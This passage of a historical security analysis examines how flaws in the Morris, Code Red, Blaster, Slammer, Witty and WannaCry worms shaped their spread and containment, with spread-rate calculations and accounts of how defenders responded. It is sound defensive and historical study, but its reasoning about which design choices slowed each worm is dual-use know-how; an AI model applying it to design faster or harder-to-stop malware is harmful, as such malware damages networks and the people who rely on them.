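One university was a poor basis for an estimate because infection rates varied widely. The worm infected between a third and a half of the machines at the SRI centre, but none at Ohio State University, where all known machines were of types it could not run on.

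### The effect of the flaw

The pile-up of copies caused most of the harm. The worm didn't delete its victims' files or send any passwords to anyone. The damage Seeley lists is mainly overloaded and crashed machines, restarts that interrupted people's work, and staff working around the clock. Some of the damage came from the reaction to the worm. Closed gateways delayed mail for days, and frightened managers at one institution wiped every disk that had been online. The court put the cost per site at between $200 and more than $53,000.

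The flaw did not stop the worm's spread and may have sped it up. Copies on the same machine tried their targets in different orders, so several copies tried more targets than one would have. Eichin and Rochlis think a machine with many copies may have spread the worm in proportion to the number of copies, which means a higher probe rate, s, in the model of worm growth. The overload helped defenders only by making them look for the cause.

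Accounts differ on whether the weak check was a mistake. Seeley says the limits on copies may have been deliberately weak, as a compromise between spreading fast and staying hidden. Spafford thinks the worm's author did not understand how it would multiply, because someone who did not care about the load would not have limited the copies at all. The court's account partly supports both explanations, since it says Morris intended a compromise but got the numbers wrong. He realised this within hours but could not correct it, because the ratio was fixed in every copy and he had built in no way to stop them. A copy that could react to the load might have changed the ratio itself, but it would still have needed to distinguish other copies from decoys.

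### Whether a quieter worm would have lasted longer

Without the overload, the worm would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. Berkeley found it because of its load, and Spafford attributes its early discovery to the multiplying copies, as do Eichin and Rochlis. Fainter signs got less attention. Cornell's mail logs show tests of the attack on the mail program from 19 October, two weeks before the release, but the first public warning came during the outbreak. Around 4 am on Thursday, Richard Basch at MIT saw a single odd error message from another machine and ignored it because he was busy with coursework. He investigated some hours later, when the message had appeared many times, and found a machine so loaded that he could hardly use it.

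The worm was not well hidden even apart from the overload. It left strange files and log entries, and before 5 am on Thursday Chris Hanson at MIT had noticed suspicious attempts to connect to several gateways every second or two. Fewer copies would have made fewer attempts, but somebody would probably have investigated the evidence eventually, though how much later is uncertain.

A quieter outbreak would have lasted until administrators patched their machines, and they had little reason to hurry before they knew of an attack. Routine restarts would not have ended it. Restarting a machine removed the worm's copies but left the weaknesses open, and it happened only once every week or two, while the worm crossed the United States in a few hours.

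A worm that neither overloaded machines nor damaged files would have done little harm, even in a longer outbreak. A quiet worm designed to do damage would have been dangerous, because it would have had more time to act. A few copies of the Morris worm outlasted the emergency, and network monitors kept recording what appeared to be its infection attempts until early December, a month after most sites had removed it.

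## Fixed addresses, dates and random seeds in Code Red

Code Red, which spread among Microsoft web servers in July 2001, had three values that were the same in every copy and that a running copy could not change: the starting value of its random number generator, the numeric address of a White House web server that it tried to flood with traffic, and the days of the month on which it switched between spreading, flooding and doing nothing. The fixed starting value limited the worm's spread until somebody released a corrected version. The fixed address made the White House site easy to protect, and defenders could predict from the dates when the worm would return.

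### One list for every copy

Programs usually get random numbers from a formula that turns a starting value, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. Version 1 of Code Red, which CAIDA dates to 12 July, used the same seed on every machine, so all copies probed the same addresses in the same order.

A simplified list shows why this slowed the worm. Suppose the list begins with twelve addresses, A to L, and only C, F, I and L belong to vulnerable hosts. The first copy runs on a machine that is not on the list, and every copy probes one address a minute, starting with A.

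| Minute | First copy probes | Copy on C probes | Copy on F probes | Copy on I probes | Victims so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | C | – | – | – | 1 |
| 6 | F | C | – | – | 2 |
| 9 | I | F | C | – | 3 |
| 12 | L | I | F | C | 4 |

The first copy finds all four victims. The others follow it through the same list and reach only machines that are already infected or not vulnerable, so the worm gains one machine every three minutes, however many copies are running. If each copy instead drew its own list from a huge range of addresses, a third of them vulnerable, each would find a new victim about every three minutes, and the number of copies would double in that time. After half an hour there would be about 1,000 copies, compared with 11 under the shared list.

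Code Red version 1 ran 100 routines at once, each with its own list of addresses, but the 100 lists were the same on every machine. Staniford and colleagues therefore describe its spread as linear, meaning it infected machines at a steady rate instead of an accelerating one.

Version 1's steady infection rate should have been very low. Version 2 sent about 11 probes per second, and roughly one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable server. If version 1 was as fast, the copy furthest ahead would have found about 80 servers a day. Yet according to *Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm* (Maiffret, 2001), administrators had reported probes from more than 12,000 machines by the evening of 18 July. Some copies may have run much faster than others, and some machines may have appeared under several addresses, but neither seems enough to explain so large a gap. Even at the reported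 figure, version 1 spread slowly, taking six days to reach 12,000 machines, while version 2 infected about 30 times as many in 14 hours.

### Watching the list

The shared list also made infected machines easy to recognise. CAIDA was monitoring a largely unused block that held one in 256 of all internet addresses, and noticed that machines infected with version 1 always probed the same 23 addresses there. Its researchers then recreated the list from the worm's code and found the same 23 addresses near the beginning. A newly infected machine probed all of them within 15 minutes, so anyone watching those addresses could identify it almost at once. The first three machines to probe them were not on the list, so CAIDA concluded that whoever released the worm had broken into them by other means. Two appeared to be in the United States and one in China.

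Permeh and Maiffret, the eEye researchers who disassembled the worm, could not explain the fixed seed. A friend of theirs suggested that the worm's author might own one of the early addresses and use it to collect a list of infected machines. Staniford and colleagues call the seed an apparent bug. It was gone within a week, in version 2. If the same person released both versions, this suggests the seed was a mistake.

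In his first report, *Initial analysis of the .ida "Code Red" Worm*, Maiffret (2001) warned that every new infection would send another round of probes to the addresses early in version 1's list, enough to overwhelm some of them. On 20 July, Jerome Alet, at the medical faculty in Nice, checked the logs for about 20 neighbouring addresses. One had received more than 3,500 attacks from 2,150 machines, while the others had received about 20 each. Version 2 can account for the attacks on the others, because at its peak it sent every address on the internet about three probes an hour, and it stayed near that level for about seven hours on 19 July. The address with more than 3,500 attacks was probably on version 1's list.

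Restarting a server cleared the worm, but if the server was on the fixed list and had not been patched, every new copy of the worm would soon probe it again and could reinfect it.

### The corrected seed

Maiffret's first report, which described the fixed seed, appeared on 17 July. Version 2 began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It used a different seed on each machine, so each copy had its own list, as in the second half of the toy example. Whether the report prompted this correction is unknown. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, counted 359,104 infected machines by midnight, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak.

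Comparing the two versions is close to a controlled experiment, because almost nothing changed except the random seed. CAIDA says the seed was the only difference. Staniford and colleagues add that version 2 stopped altering infected servers' web pages, but that would hardly have affected how fast it spread. The vulnerable servers were also largely the same, because most owners had not yet installed the patch Microsoft released on 26 June.

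The fixed seed in principle gave those owners an extra week, but few could have used it, because eEye received its first logs of the attacks on 13 July and published its warning on 17 July.

### Moving the White House site

To contact a site by name, such as www.whitehouse.gov, a computer has to look up the site's numeric address, which the owner can change at any time. Code Red skipped the lookup and used a stored address for www1, one of two White House web servers. It would attack that address even if the site had moved.

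The flood was due at midnight UTC on 20 July (8 pm on the 19th in Washington). eEye's full analysis had come out about 18 hours earlier. It included the target's numeric address but mostly referred to the target by name, and some network operators were still unsure what the worm would do. Nineteen minutes before the flood, Jasper Wallace of the British firm Internet Vision asked on the operators' mailing list whether the worm would look up the name. If so, the White House could redirect the name to a harmless address. He preferred an unused address to one that pointed each infected machine back at itself, because an unused address would still let operators see the traffic and trace its source. He also noted that computers could keep using the old address for up to 24 hours after a change.

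An hour and a half into the attack, Ryan Russell of SecurityFocus reported that the White House site was still up. Its domain name now pointed only to the second server, www2. The site's provider, apparently BBN, was discarding all traffic for the old IP address where other networks connected to its own.

Moving the site to a new address might not have been enough by itself. The old and new IP addresses were consecutive, so the servers probably shared a connection, and a flood aimed at one could have crowded out visitors to the other. Blocking traffic to the old address kept the flood away from that connection. Blocking it without moving the site would have cut off visitors whose domain lookups still led to www1.

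Other operators blocked the address inside their own networks, closer to the infected machines. Dave Stewart did this "along with many others", and expected that networks without such a block could become congested if they contained many infected machines. Another operator, Sabri Berisha, blocked the address of www2 by mistake, which cut his network off from the working site and did not stop the flood. A fellow subscriber corrected him and posted both addresses.

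Providers had surprisingly little flood traffic to block. Vern Paxson, who was tracing traffic to both addresses from several locations, reported more than five hours after the start that he was not seeing much. A check in the worm's code may explain this. According to Moore and Shannon, each copy checked that a web server was answering at the target address before it began to flood. Once providers discarded the traffic, most copies would have received no answer and sent nothing further. Moore and Shannon write that the numeric target and this check made the attack "trivially easy to disable".

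The White House said only that it had taken preventive measures, according to ABC News' *'Code Red' Virus Aims at Whitehouse.gov* (2001). *Information Security* (Rhodes, 2001), General Accounting Office testimony to Congress, cites reports that the White House had to change the site's address.

These measures protected the target but did not remove the worm from any infected machine. Maiffret called the block "the right thing to do" but warned the same evening that the worm would start again on the first of the next month.

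### The monthly calendar

Each copy read the date from its machine's clock and acted accordingly.

| Days of the month | What a copy did | What happened in July 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | Probed random addresses, unless it found the marker file described earlier | Version 2 spread for 14 hours on the 19th |
| 20 to 27 or 28 | Tried to flood the White House address | The flood failed |
| The rest | Stayed in memory without acting | Officials prepared for 1 August |

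CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-23 Continued Threat of the "Code Red" Worm* (2001) gives the 27th as the end of the flood, while CAIDA gives the 28th. In its full analysis, eEye at first mistook the worm's date check for a time-of-day check and described flooding from 20:00 UTC until midnight. Others corrected this on the mailing lists within a day.

Version 2 appeared on the last day of the month on which it could spread, but the cut-off came too late to spare many servers. Staniford and colleagues found that the number of infected machines had stopped rising a few hours before midnight, because the worm had already reached most of the servers it could. Moore and Shannon agree that growth was slowing, but think the worm would have infected more machines without the cut-off. The 12 days in which most copies did not probe helped more, because owners could patch a server without the worm returning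 before they finished, as had happened to many of them on 19 July.

Analysts disagreed about whether Code Red would return. Stewart had seen a claim that copies went dormant permanently after the 28th. If that was right, and every infected machine had the correct date, no active copy would have been left to start the second wave. But some infected machines had wrong clocks, and Staniford and colleagues conclude that these kept the worm active through the quiet days and let it spread again on 1 August, when machines with correct clocks could pass it on too.

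On 26 July, CERT/CC predicted the hour of Code Red's return, five days ahead. It believed that tens of thousands of systems were already infected or open to reinfection, and that the worm would reach nearly all vulnerable systems by 2 August. On 30 July, the FBI and private companies publicly urged administrators to patch. They could give this warning only because the worm was set to resume spreading at a known hour, as the Los Angeles Times' *'Code Red' Unleashed on the Web* explained. Defenders had no comparable forecast for any other worm discussed so far.

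### The return on 1 August

The worm started spreading again on schedule. CAIDA counted about 275,000 infected addresses in the first 24 hours, roughly three quarters of the July figure. The second wave also spread more slowly, infecting 29,710 machines in its peak hour, in the early afternoon UTC, which was about a quarter of July's peak rate. CAIDA attributes the smaller total to patching.

To find out how quickly owners patched, CAIDA tested 10,000 machines every day from 24 July to 28 August, chosen at random from those infected on 19 July. In the last week of July, the share with the patch grew by an average of only 1.5 per cent a day, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return. After the worm began to spread again, the share rose from 32 to 64 per cent. Advance warning evidently led fewer owners to patch than the outbreak did, although some of the later patching may have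 been a response to Code Red II, an unrelated worm that used the same weakness from 4 August.

If 32 per cent of the servers had been patched, 68 per cent would still have been vulnerable on 1 August, but the estimate from the worm's growth rates is a little under 40 per cent. Part of the difference may come from machines that did not answer the survey. CAIDA's percentages appear to leave them out, but some of their owners had probably switched off the web server or put it behind a filter, which would have blocked the worm as well as the survey.

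The count of 275,000 may also be too high, because many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects. Between 2 and 16 August, CAIDA saw two million addresses spreading the worm, but never more than about 143,000 in the same ten minutes. That peak is about 40 per cent of the July total, close to the estimate from the growth rates. The match is rough because it compares machines active at one moment with machines counted over a day, and because CAIDA could not distinguish Code Red from Code Red II in this data.

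By 14 August, owners had patched 66 per cent of the surveyed machines in the United Kingdom and 60 per cent in the United States, but only 20 per cent in South Korea and 13 per cent in China. CAIDA blames poor communication with non-English-speaking countries. Language can't be the whole explanation, because owners had patched 56 per cent of machines in Germany and only 37 per cent in Australia.

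Many owners probably did not know they had anything to patch. Companies leave real web servers running overnight, but the number of infected machines rose sharply at about 8 am local time and fell in the afternoon and evening. CAIDA suspects that these were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server. Technical expertise did not always prevent infection either, since the parts of the internet with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

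Code Red kept returning every month. Staniford and colleagues observed in 2002 that it came back stronger each time, but they could not say why. The date of each return was known in advance, yet the remaining machines stayed unpatched.

### Blaster and the withdrawn domain

Two years later, the Blaster worm's code also revealed its target in advance. Blaster appeared on 11 August 2003 and spread through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch on 16 July. Its copies were programmed to flood windowsupdate.com, a Microsoft address for software updates, from 16 August. Route Fifty's *Microsoft tries to shut out MSBlaster* (2003) reported at least 300,000 infected machines by the eve of the attack.

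Blaster targeted a domain name instead of a fixed IP address, so the defence that had worked against Code Red did not work against it. CERT/CC (2003) said that blocking the site by IP address would be difficult because the name might not always resolve to the same address. It also warned against blocking the site carelessly, since some organisations used it to get patches, including the one that protected against Blaster.

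A worm that targets a name has a different weakness, because the owner can withdraw the name. On 15 August, Microsoft stopped windowsupdate.com from leading to any address, so infected machines that looked it up had no address to attack. The White House had instead kept its name and changed the address behind it. Microsoft kept its update servers running, and Windows reached them through another name, windowsupdate.microsoft.com. According to *Windows Update Site Withstands Blaster* (Fisher, 2003), the abandoned name had only ever redirected visitors to the real site.

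That made the old name easy to give up. People who typed it got an error message in a week when millions wanted the patch, but they could still reach the update site through Microsoft's main page. The same defence would have been much more disruptive for a company whose customers knew it by a single name.

The attack started at midnight local time, which in eastern Australia was 10 am on 15 August US Eastern time. Microsoft saw some traffic but nothing unusual. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, had expected little from the flood even before Microsoft acted. Machines that were already infected would join in only after a restart, Microsoft spread its update traffic over many servers, and internet providers had had time to prepare filters. These factors make it uncertain how much damage the withdrawal prevented. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Worm Attack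 Succeeds and Fails at the Same Time* (2003) held that no web server could have survived the load.

Withdrawing the name did not remove the worm from infected machines. Lloyd Taylor of Keynote Systems, which monitored internet performance, told Route Fifty that the withdrawal was a spot fix that would not slow the worm, and that only updating every machine would defeat it. Infected machines would keep trying to attack until the end of the year. After the flood failed, Symantec had counted more than 572,000 infected addresses, and Blaster was still spreading at about 15 per cent of its peak rate.

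## Memory-only residence and the rebooting of Slammer

Slammer, the worm that attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, existed only in working memory, so restarting a machine erased it. But restarting did not fix the flaw that had let the worm in, and at the height of the outbreak a new copy reached the average internet address every 78 seconds. To keep a machine clean, administrators had to block the worm's messages or install the patch before putting the database back online.

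### What a restart removes

Restarting a computer clears its working memory and reloads from disk the programs set to start automatically. Malware survives a restart only if it has left a file or a setting on the disk, and Slammer left neither. It arrived as a message too long for the space the database program had reserved, and its code then ran inside that program. A restart removed the worm by loading a clean copy of the program from disk, but that copy had the same weakness.

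About two hours and twenty minutes into the Slammer outbreak, Stewart (2003), in *SQL Server Worm?*, told other network operators that he could see no new files on an infected server and that it had stopped sending traffic after a restart. He had also blocked the worm's messages, which were still arriving in large numbers. Without the block, the server would probably soon have been reinfected.

Both versions of Code Red also lived only in memory.

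Restarting a server removed the worm but not anything that other attackers might have left on disk. The weakness had been public for six months, and Panko (2003), in *Slammer*, reports Johannes Ullrich's warning that others might already have used it to break into the same servers. CERT/CC referred owners of infected machines to its general instructions for recovering from a break-in.

### Fourteen seconds to clean a machine

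Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet, with 376 bytes of code and the rest addressing information. Code Red was about ten times as large, and it had to open a connection and wait for an answer before it could send itself. Slammer sent itself without waiting, so only the speed of the infected machine's internet connection limited how fast it could spread. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* calculates that a copy could send 280 probes per second over a 1-megabit connection and 28,000 over a 100-megabit one. Early in the outbreak, copies averaged about 4,000 probes per second, compared with roughly six for Code Red.

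*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. They treat this as a minimum because some copies never probed the monitored addresses.

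These figures give the worm's early spread rate, K, from the formula for worms that pick addresses at random:

K = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.07 per second

For the outbreak to shrink, defenders would have had to clean machines faster than this, on average within 1/0.07, or about 14 seconds, of infection. A database server of that time took longer than that just to restart. For Code Red, the equivalent limit was 33 minutes.

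The true limit was probably even shorter. A K of 0.07 implies that infections doubled every 10 seconds, but the measured doubling time was 8.5 seconds. One likely reason for the difference is that 75,000 infected machines is too low. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) puts the number Slammer infected at 75,000 to 100,000, and the formula matches the measured doubling time at 87,000.

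Another measurement suggests even faster growth. In their first report on the worm, Moore and colleagues estimate that each copy infected about seven machines a minute, and they equate this with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. But that is how long one copy took to find one victim. Because each victim began infecting others at once, the total would have doubled in about six seconds at that rate, and defenders would have had less than nine seconds to deal with each infected machine. The estimates differ by less than a factor of two, and people could not have responded fast enough under any of them.

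### How soon the next copy arrived

Slammer reached its full speed of more than 55 million probes per second across the internet in about three minutes. It could not go much faster because its copies had to share the capacity of the same connections. Without that limit, 75,000 machines each sending 4,000 probes per second would have sent 300 million per second.

Even at the lower rate, a restarted machine was soon probed again. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, so 55 million probes per second reached each one every 78 seconds on average. The probes arrived at random, so the wait varied, and the chance of receiving at least one within *t* seconds was 1 − e^(−t/78). At its peak, Code Red had about 359,000 infected machines, each sending roughly six probes per second, so it reached each address about once every 33 minutes. At 11 probes per second, the higher figure given earlier for its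 second version, the average wait would have been about 18 minutes. The table compares the two worms, using the lower rate for Code Red.

| Time online since the restart | Chance of a Slammer probe (per cent) | Chance of a Code Red probe (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 54 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | 98 | 14 |
| 20 minutes | almost 100 | 45 |
| 1 hour | almost 100 | 84 |

One probe was enough to infect an unpatched machine that no filter protected. An administrator who restarted a web server during the Code Red outbreak had some chance of installing the patch before the worm reinfected it, although many servers were reinfected first. During the Slammer outbreak, administrators had almost no chance of patching a restarted machine in time. Panko likewise expected most restarted hosts to be reinfected within minutes unless somebody patched them before reconnecting them.

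The average wait may have been longer than 78 seconds. Moore and colleagues' first report also states that at its peak rate the worm would have covered 90 per cent of the internet in a little over ten minutes, whereas 55 million random probes per second would do it in three. The report doesn't explain the difference. If the slower figure is right, the average wait was a little over four minutes, still too short to download and install the patch.

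Being only in memory therefore did little to limit the worm while the outbreak lasted. Restarting a machine removed the worm, but other copies reinfected the machine within minutes.

### Filter first, then patch

A computer uses numbered channels, called ports, to pass incoming messages to the right program. Slammer sent all its messages to port 1434, where the database program responds to requests for information on how to connect to it. Few organisations needed to receive such requests from the internet, so filters on this port blocked almost nothing but the worm. Panko objects that the filters often stopped legitimate messages too, but most networks could do without those for a while.

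The filters came too late to prevent infections, but they blocked the traffic, which was the main cause of damage. Slammer deleted nothing, but by flooding networks and tying up database servers, it cut off most broadband customers in South Korea and made most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines unavailable. Emergency dispatchers outside Seattle had to work on paper.

In *Slammer* (2023), published on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, John Kristoff recalls the worm's effects on the university network where he worked in 2003. A handful of infected machines filled the university's entire internet connection. He remembers widespread trouble that lasted many hours, until more networks had filters and owners had taken infected machines offline. Some large providers objected to filtering on principle because they saw their job as delivering whatever their customers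 sent, but many of them temporarily blocked port 1434.

A filter at the edge of a network did nothing about copies already inside, and it protected unpatched machines only while it was running. More than two years after the outbreak, an administrator wrote in *Blocking port udp/tcp 1433/1434* (2005), a message to NANOG, the North American network operators' mailing list, that updating his filter switched it off for perhaps a few seconds. Almost every time he did this, his sensors raised an alarm, often for the Slammer packet itself.

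The lasting repair was the patch, and the order of the steps mattered. AusCERT's *Serious Worm Activity update* (2003) advised administrators to download the patch before they restarted. Microsoft's *A denial of service security issue about the W32.Slammer worm* told them to stop the database from starting automatically, restart the computer, install the patch, and then turn automatic starting back on. Aitel (2003), in *MS SQL WORM IS DESTROYING INTERNET BLOCK PORT 1434!*, recommended patching every copy of the database program on the machine while none was running, and restarting the machine before using them again. Microsoft's and Aitel's procedures both kept the database off until the patch was installed, so a new copy of the worm could not infect the machine in the meantime.

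Patching was difficult. According to Panko, administrators had to make many changes by hand to install the original patch of July 2002, and it did not work on systems that lacked an earlier update. A second patch in October could undo the first one's protection if the administrator missed an option during installation. Microsoft released a simpler package on 17 January 2003, but many companies were probably still testing it when the outbreak began eight days later.

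Many owners also did not know they had the vulnerable software, because other products included a smaller version of it. Russ Cooper of the security company TruSecure found that half of the 4,000 computers on its network were vulnerable. Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, had patched all its servers in July 2002, but infected desktop computers still congested its network.

After the outbreak, Kristoff added a defence that did not depend on the port number. Each section of his university's network could carry 100 megabits per second, but he allowed only 10 megabits per second of the kind of outgoing traffic Slammer used. Ordinary programs almost never needed that much. An infected machine could still have sent probes, but at no more than a tenth of the speed, and reaching the limit would have revealed the infection.

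### Twenty years of leftover traffic

Although any restart erased it, Slammer kept circulating for well over a decade. Ullrich (2016), in *Take Back Wednesday?*, recalls 20,000 to 30,000 addresses a day sending Slammer-type traffic in 2003 and 2004. Liston (2010), in *Cyber Security Awareness Month Activity*, counted 153 addresses that set off Slammer alarms at his workplace on a single day in October 2010. He complained that people had dismissed the worm as background radiation, and started a month-long campaign to persuade owners to clean their machines.

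A small number of infected machines could still produce a great deal of traffic. In *Internet Background Radiation Revisited*, Wustrow, Karir and colleagues monitored a mostly unused block containing one in 256 internet addresses during one week each February. The share of packets of the type Slammer used rose from 7 per cent in 2007 to 50 per cent in 2008, and the contents of those sent to port 1434 matched the worm. The resurgence, five years after the outbreak, puzzled the researchers. Their totals imply about 1.4 billion more packets of this type in the 2008 week than in the 2007 one. About 150 infected machines, each sending 4,000 probes per second, could have sent all the extra packets.

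Slammer's traffic suddenly collapsed in March 2011. Daily figures in *Port 1434* (Shortt, 2011) show about 52,000 reports a day in the first eight days of the month and about 1,200 a day from the 11th to the 20th. The number of addresses sending the traffic fell much less, from about 136 a day to 40. Kaspersky's *The decline and fall of Slammer?* describes a similar pattern. The number of computers the worm tried to attack each day dropped from more than 200,000 to about 15,000, while the number of attacking machines fell by a little more than half.

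Nobody has established the cause. Kaspersky found that neither the earthquake in Japan nor a set of Microsoft patches explained the drop. It also rejected the possibility that a large internet provider had begun filtering the port, because attacks had fallen in countries that no single provider serves. That argument is weak because each infected machine probed addresses all over the world, so stopping a few fast ones would reduce attacks everywhere. A reader of Shortt's post, who had data from the university in Aachen, reported that one address had accounted for two thirds of the Slammer traffic there in the last day and a half before the drop.

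Even at this stage, restarts alone could not have eliminated the worm. If 136 machines each sent 4,000 probes per second, any given address would receive one about every two hours. An owner who restarted an infected machine once a week would have kept it clean for only about two hours each time. Filters along the route would have delayed reinfection, but preventing it required a patch, a permanent filter or retiring the machine.

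In late 2016, the security company Check Point reported a "massive surge" in Slammer attacks, according to SiliconANGLE (2017). Ullrich looked into similar reports at the time and found only about 50 addresses a day still probing the port, so the surge was large only compared with the very low level before it.

Kristoff searched for the worm again shortly before its twentieth anniversary. He recorded traffic at about 300 systems around the internet for several weeks and saw no Slammer packets. This is strong evidence that the worm had disappeared from the public internet, because a single copy sending 4,000 probes per second would have reached one of the 300 systems about once an hour, and a copy on a 1-megabit connection would have reached one about every 14 hours. Copies might survive on private networks or behind filters. When a subscriber to the operators' mailing list wrote in February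 2026 that Slammer was still spreading, John (2026) replied that he had looked from many places a few years earlier without finding it, and asked for evidence.

### Faulty random numbers in Slammer and Witty

Slammer had a second flaw, in the formula that chose its targets. A well-chosen formula passes through every possible address before it repeats. Slammer's programmer used a wrong constant and failed to clear a leftover value, which then altered that constant. As a result, the addresses fell into many separate loops, and each copy stayed on the loop where it started, so no copy could reach the whole internet.

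This protected nobody for long, because copies started in different places. Suppose there are only twelve addresses, in three loops.

| Addresses in the loop | Chance that a copy starts there | Share of that copy's probes per address | Overall share per address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

Fewer copies land on a short loop of addresses, but each one probes its addresses more often, so every address gets an equal share of the probes. Slammer took its starting number from how many milliseconds had passed since the machine last started, which differed between machines. If every copy had started from the same number, as in the first version of Code Red, most of the internet would have been out of reach. Moore and colleagues expected that, with tens of thousands of different starting points, every address would eventually get a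 probe from at least one copy. Weaver and colleagues concluded that the faults "did not limit spread much".

The fault had a small local benefit. Many copies could never probe their own network, and the others would probably have needed several minutes to do so. If a site's firewall blocked copies from outside but one got in by another route, it might not have reached the other machines there. But the fault also hindered defenders. With earlier worms, anyone monitoring a large block of addresses could list the infected machines as they probed it. Many Slammer copies never probed the monitored blocks, so their machines were missing from those lists.

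The Witty worm, released in March 2004, had a different fault that left it completely unable to reach some addresses. It attacked security products made by Internet Security Systems and gradually overwrote its victims' disks. Shannon and Moore estimate that it infected at most 12,000 machines, most of them within 45 minutes. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) found that Witty's random number formula was correct but that the worm used the results badly. It made each address by joining half of one number to half of the next. Some addresses came up twice in a full cycle, so an equal number, 431,554,560 or 10.05 per cent of the total, never came up.

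The gaps did not slow the early outbreak. For every address that Witty missed, it probed another address twice as often, so each copy still found vulnerable hosts at the same average rate. Machines at the doubly probed addresses caught the worm sooner. After 1,000 seconds, Witty had infected half of the doubly probed machines that it would reach in the first 75 minutes, compared with about a third of those it probed at the normal rate.

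Of the 12,451 infected addresses that Kumar and colleagues examined, 404 were ones Witty could not generate. Some probably belonged to machines on a list that the attacker used to start the outbreak. Others may have caught the worm while inspecting traffic meant for different machines, as some of the vulnerable products were designed to do. If Witty had probed the addresses it could not generate at the normal rate, about 1,340 of them would probably have shown up as infected, so the fault seems to have spared about 900 machines.

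Those machines were scattered almost evenly across the internet, and their owners could not have known during the outbreak that the machines were safe. They still needed the patch, because the fault protected them only from Witty's own random probes. Restarting an infected machine stopped the worm but could not restore the data it had overwritten, and some machines would no longer start. Half of the infected machines were inactive within 12 hours. Filtering and cleaning contributed, but Shannon and Moore believe the main reason was that the worm had crashed its hosts.

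## How much of the containment the flaws explain

A flaw contained a worm only if the outbreak would have lasted longer or done more harm without it. Judging this requires knowing what else slowed the worm and when the worm began to decline. The best evidence comes from later versions that lacked the flaw, because their outbreaks come close to repeating the original without it.

| Worm | Flaw | Effect | What ended the outbreak |
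|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | Weak limit on copies | Overloaded machines, which exposed the worm | Patches and disconnection |
| Code Red, version 1 | Same seed in every copy | Kept the spread slow for a week | A corrected version overtook it |
| Code Red, version 2 | Fixed target and dates | The flood failed and spreading paused for 12 days | Its own calendar, until the next month |
| Slammer | Memory-only residence | Made single machines easy to clean | A shortage of new hosts, then filters and patches |
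| WannaCry | Exit check on an unregistered domain | New copies quit if they could reach the domain | Registration of the domain |

### When the worms began to decline

On 19 July 2001, CAIDA recorded when each machine infected with Code Red stopped probing. A few stopped during the day because their owners had patched, restarted or filtered them. Most stopped in the last hour before midnight UTC, when the worm was programmed to stop spreading. Defenders therefore contributed very little to the halt, which lasted only until the worm returned on 1 August.

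The Morris worm declined after people found fixes for it. Spafford dates the return to near-normal traffic to Tuesday 8 November, five days after Bostic's first patch. The overload may have sped up the recovery, but it removed no copies. Slammer stopped growing because it ran out of vulnerable hosts, not because it resided only in memory.

WannaCry is the one case in which a flaw explains most of the halt. That weekend, the SANS Internet Storm Center also told administrators to install a patch Microsoft had released that Friday for Windows XP and Server 2003, switch off an old file-sharing protocol and update their antivirus software. But these steps took effect one network or machine at a time, while the domain registration worked at once.

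### What WannaCry's sinkhole counted

A new copy of the worm contacts the sinkhole after it has entered a machine, so its request is a sign that patches, filters and antivirus software all failed there. Kryptos Logic counted about 100,000 addresses in the first two days and 727,000 after two weeks. By December 2017, it had counted about 900 million requests, and at least 100 million more were arriving each month. Some new infections came from companies that set up computers from old copies of Windows, which the worm could reach before the updates were installed.

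These figures suggest that the other measures would not have contained WannaCry quickly. But they don't reliably indicate how many machines it would have encrypted, because many requests came from restarts or repeated infections of the same machine, and one address could represent a whole company.

Because the kill switch left files intact, it also made patching seem less urgent. Without the kill switch, WannaCry would have done far more damage, but more owners would probably have patched, as they did when Code Red returned. The worm might then have run out of unpatched machines earlier.

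### Later versions of WannaCry

A version of WannaCry that differed only in its domain reached a Kaspersky customer in Russia at 01:53 GMT on 14 May, about 35 hours after Hutchins registered the original domain. The security researcher Matthieu Suiche received a copy, found the new domain in under a minute and registered it, as he describes in *WannaCry — New Variants Detected!* (2017). About 10,000 machines in 76 countries soon contacted it. The next day, Check Point registered another version's domain, which was receiving about one request per second, according to the company's post *WannaCry – New Kill-Switch, New Sinkhole* (2017).

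These versions kept the check that had stopped the original. Kryptos Logic saw no point in keeping it and guessed that someone with basic skills had edited the worm. The versions hardly spread, which Kryptos Logic credits mainly to the researchers who quickly registered the new domains, though it adds that most organisations had already begun locking down their networks.

A version without a working check also turned up on 14 May, on a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. It could still spread but couldn't encrypt anything, because the archive holding its encryption program was damaged. Kaspersky had not yet seen it on any customer's machine. Suiche thought the damage was probably a temporary mistake and warned that worse was to come.

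Apparently nobody corrected the mistake. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos's software blocked 5.1 million attempts to install WannaCry on unpatched machines. Mackenzie found 12,481 different files among them. The original appeared only 40 times, and somebody may have been testing it. He obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for 97.8 per cent of the detections. All of them lacked a working check and had a damaged archive. The most common, with 29 per cent of the detections, was the one Suiche had described in May 2017.

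A version without WannaCry's best-known flaw existed within two days and was still spreading more than a year later. It did little harm because it had a second fault, which nobody repaired. Sophos blocked 4.3 million of its attempts to spread in August 2019, though some of the increase to that number may reflect changes in Sophos's customer base.

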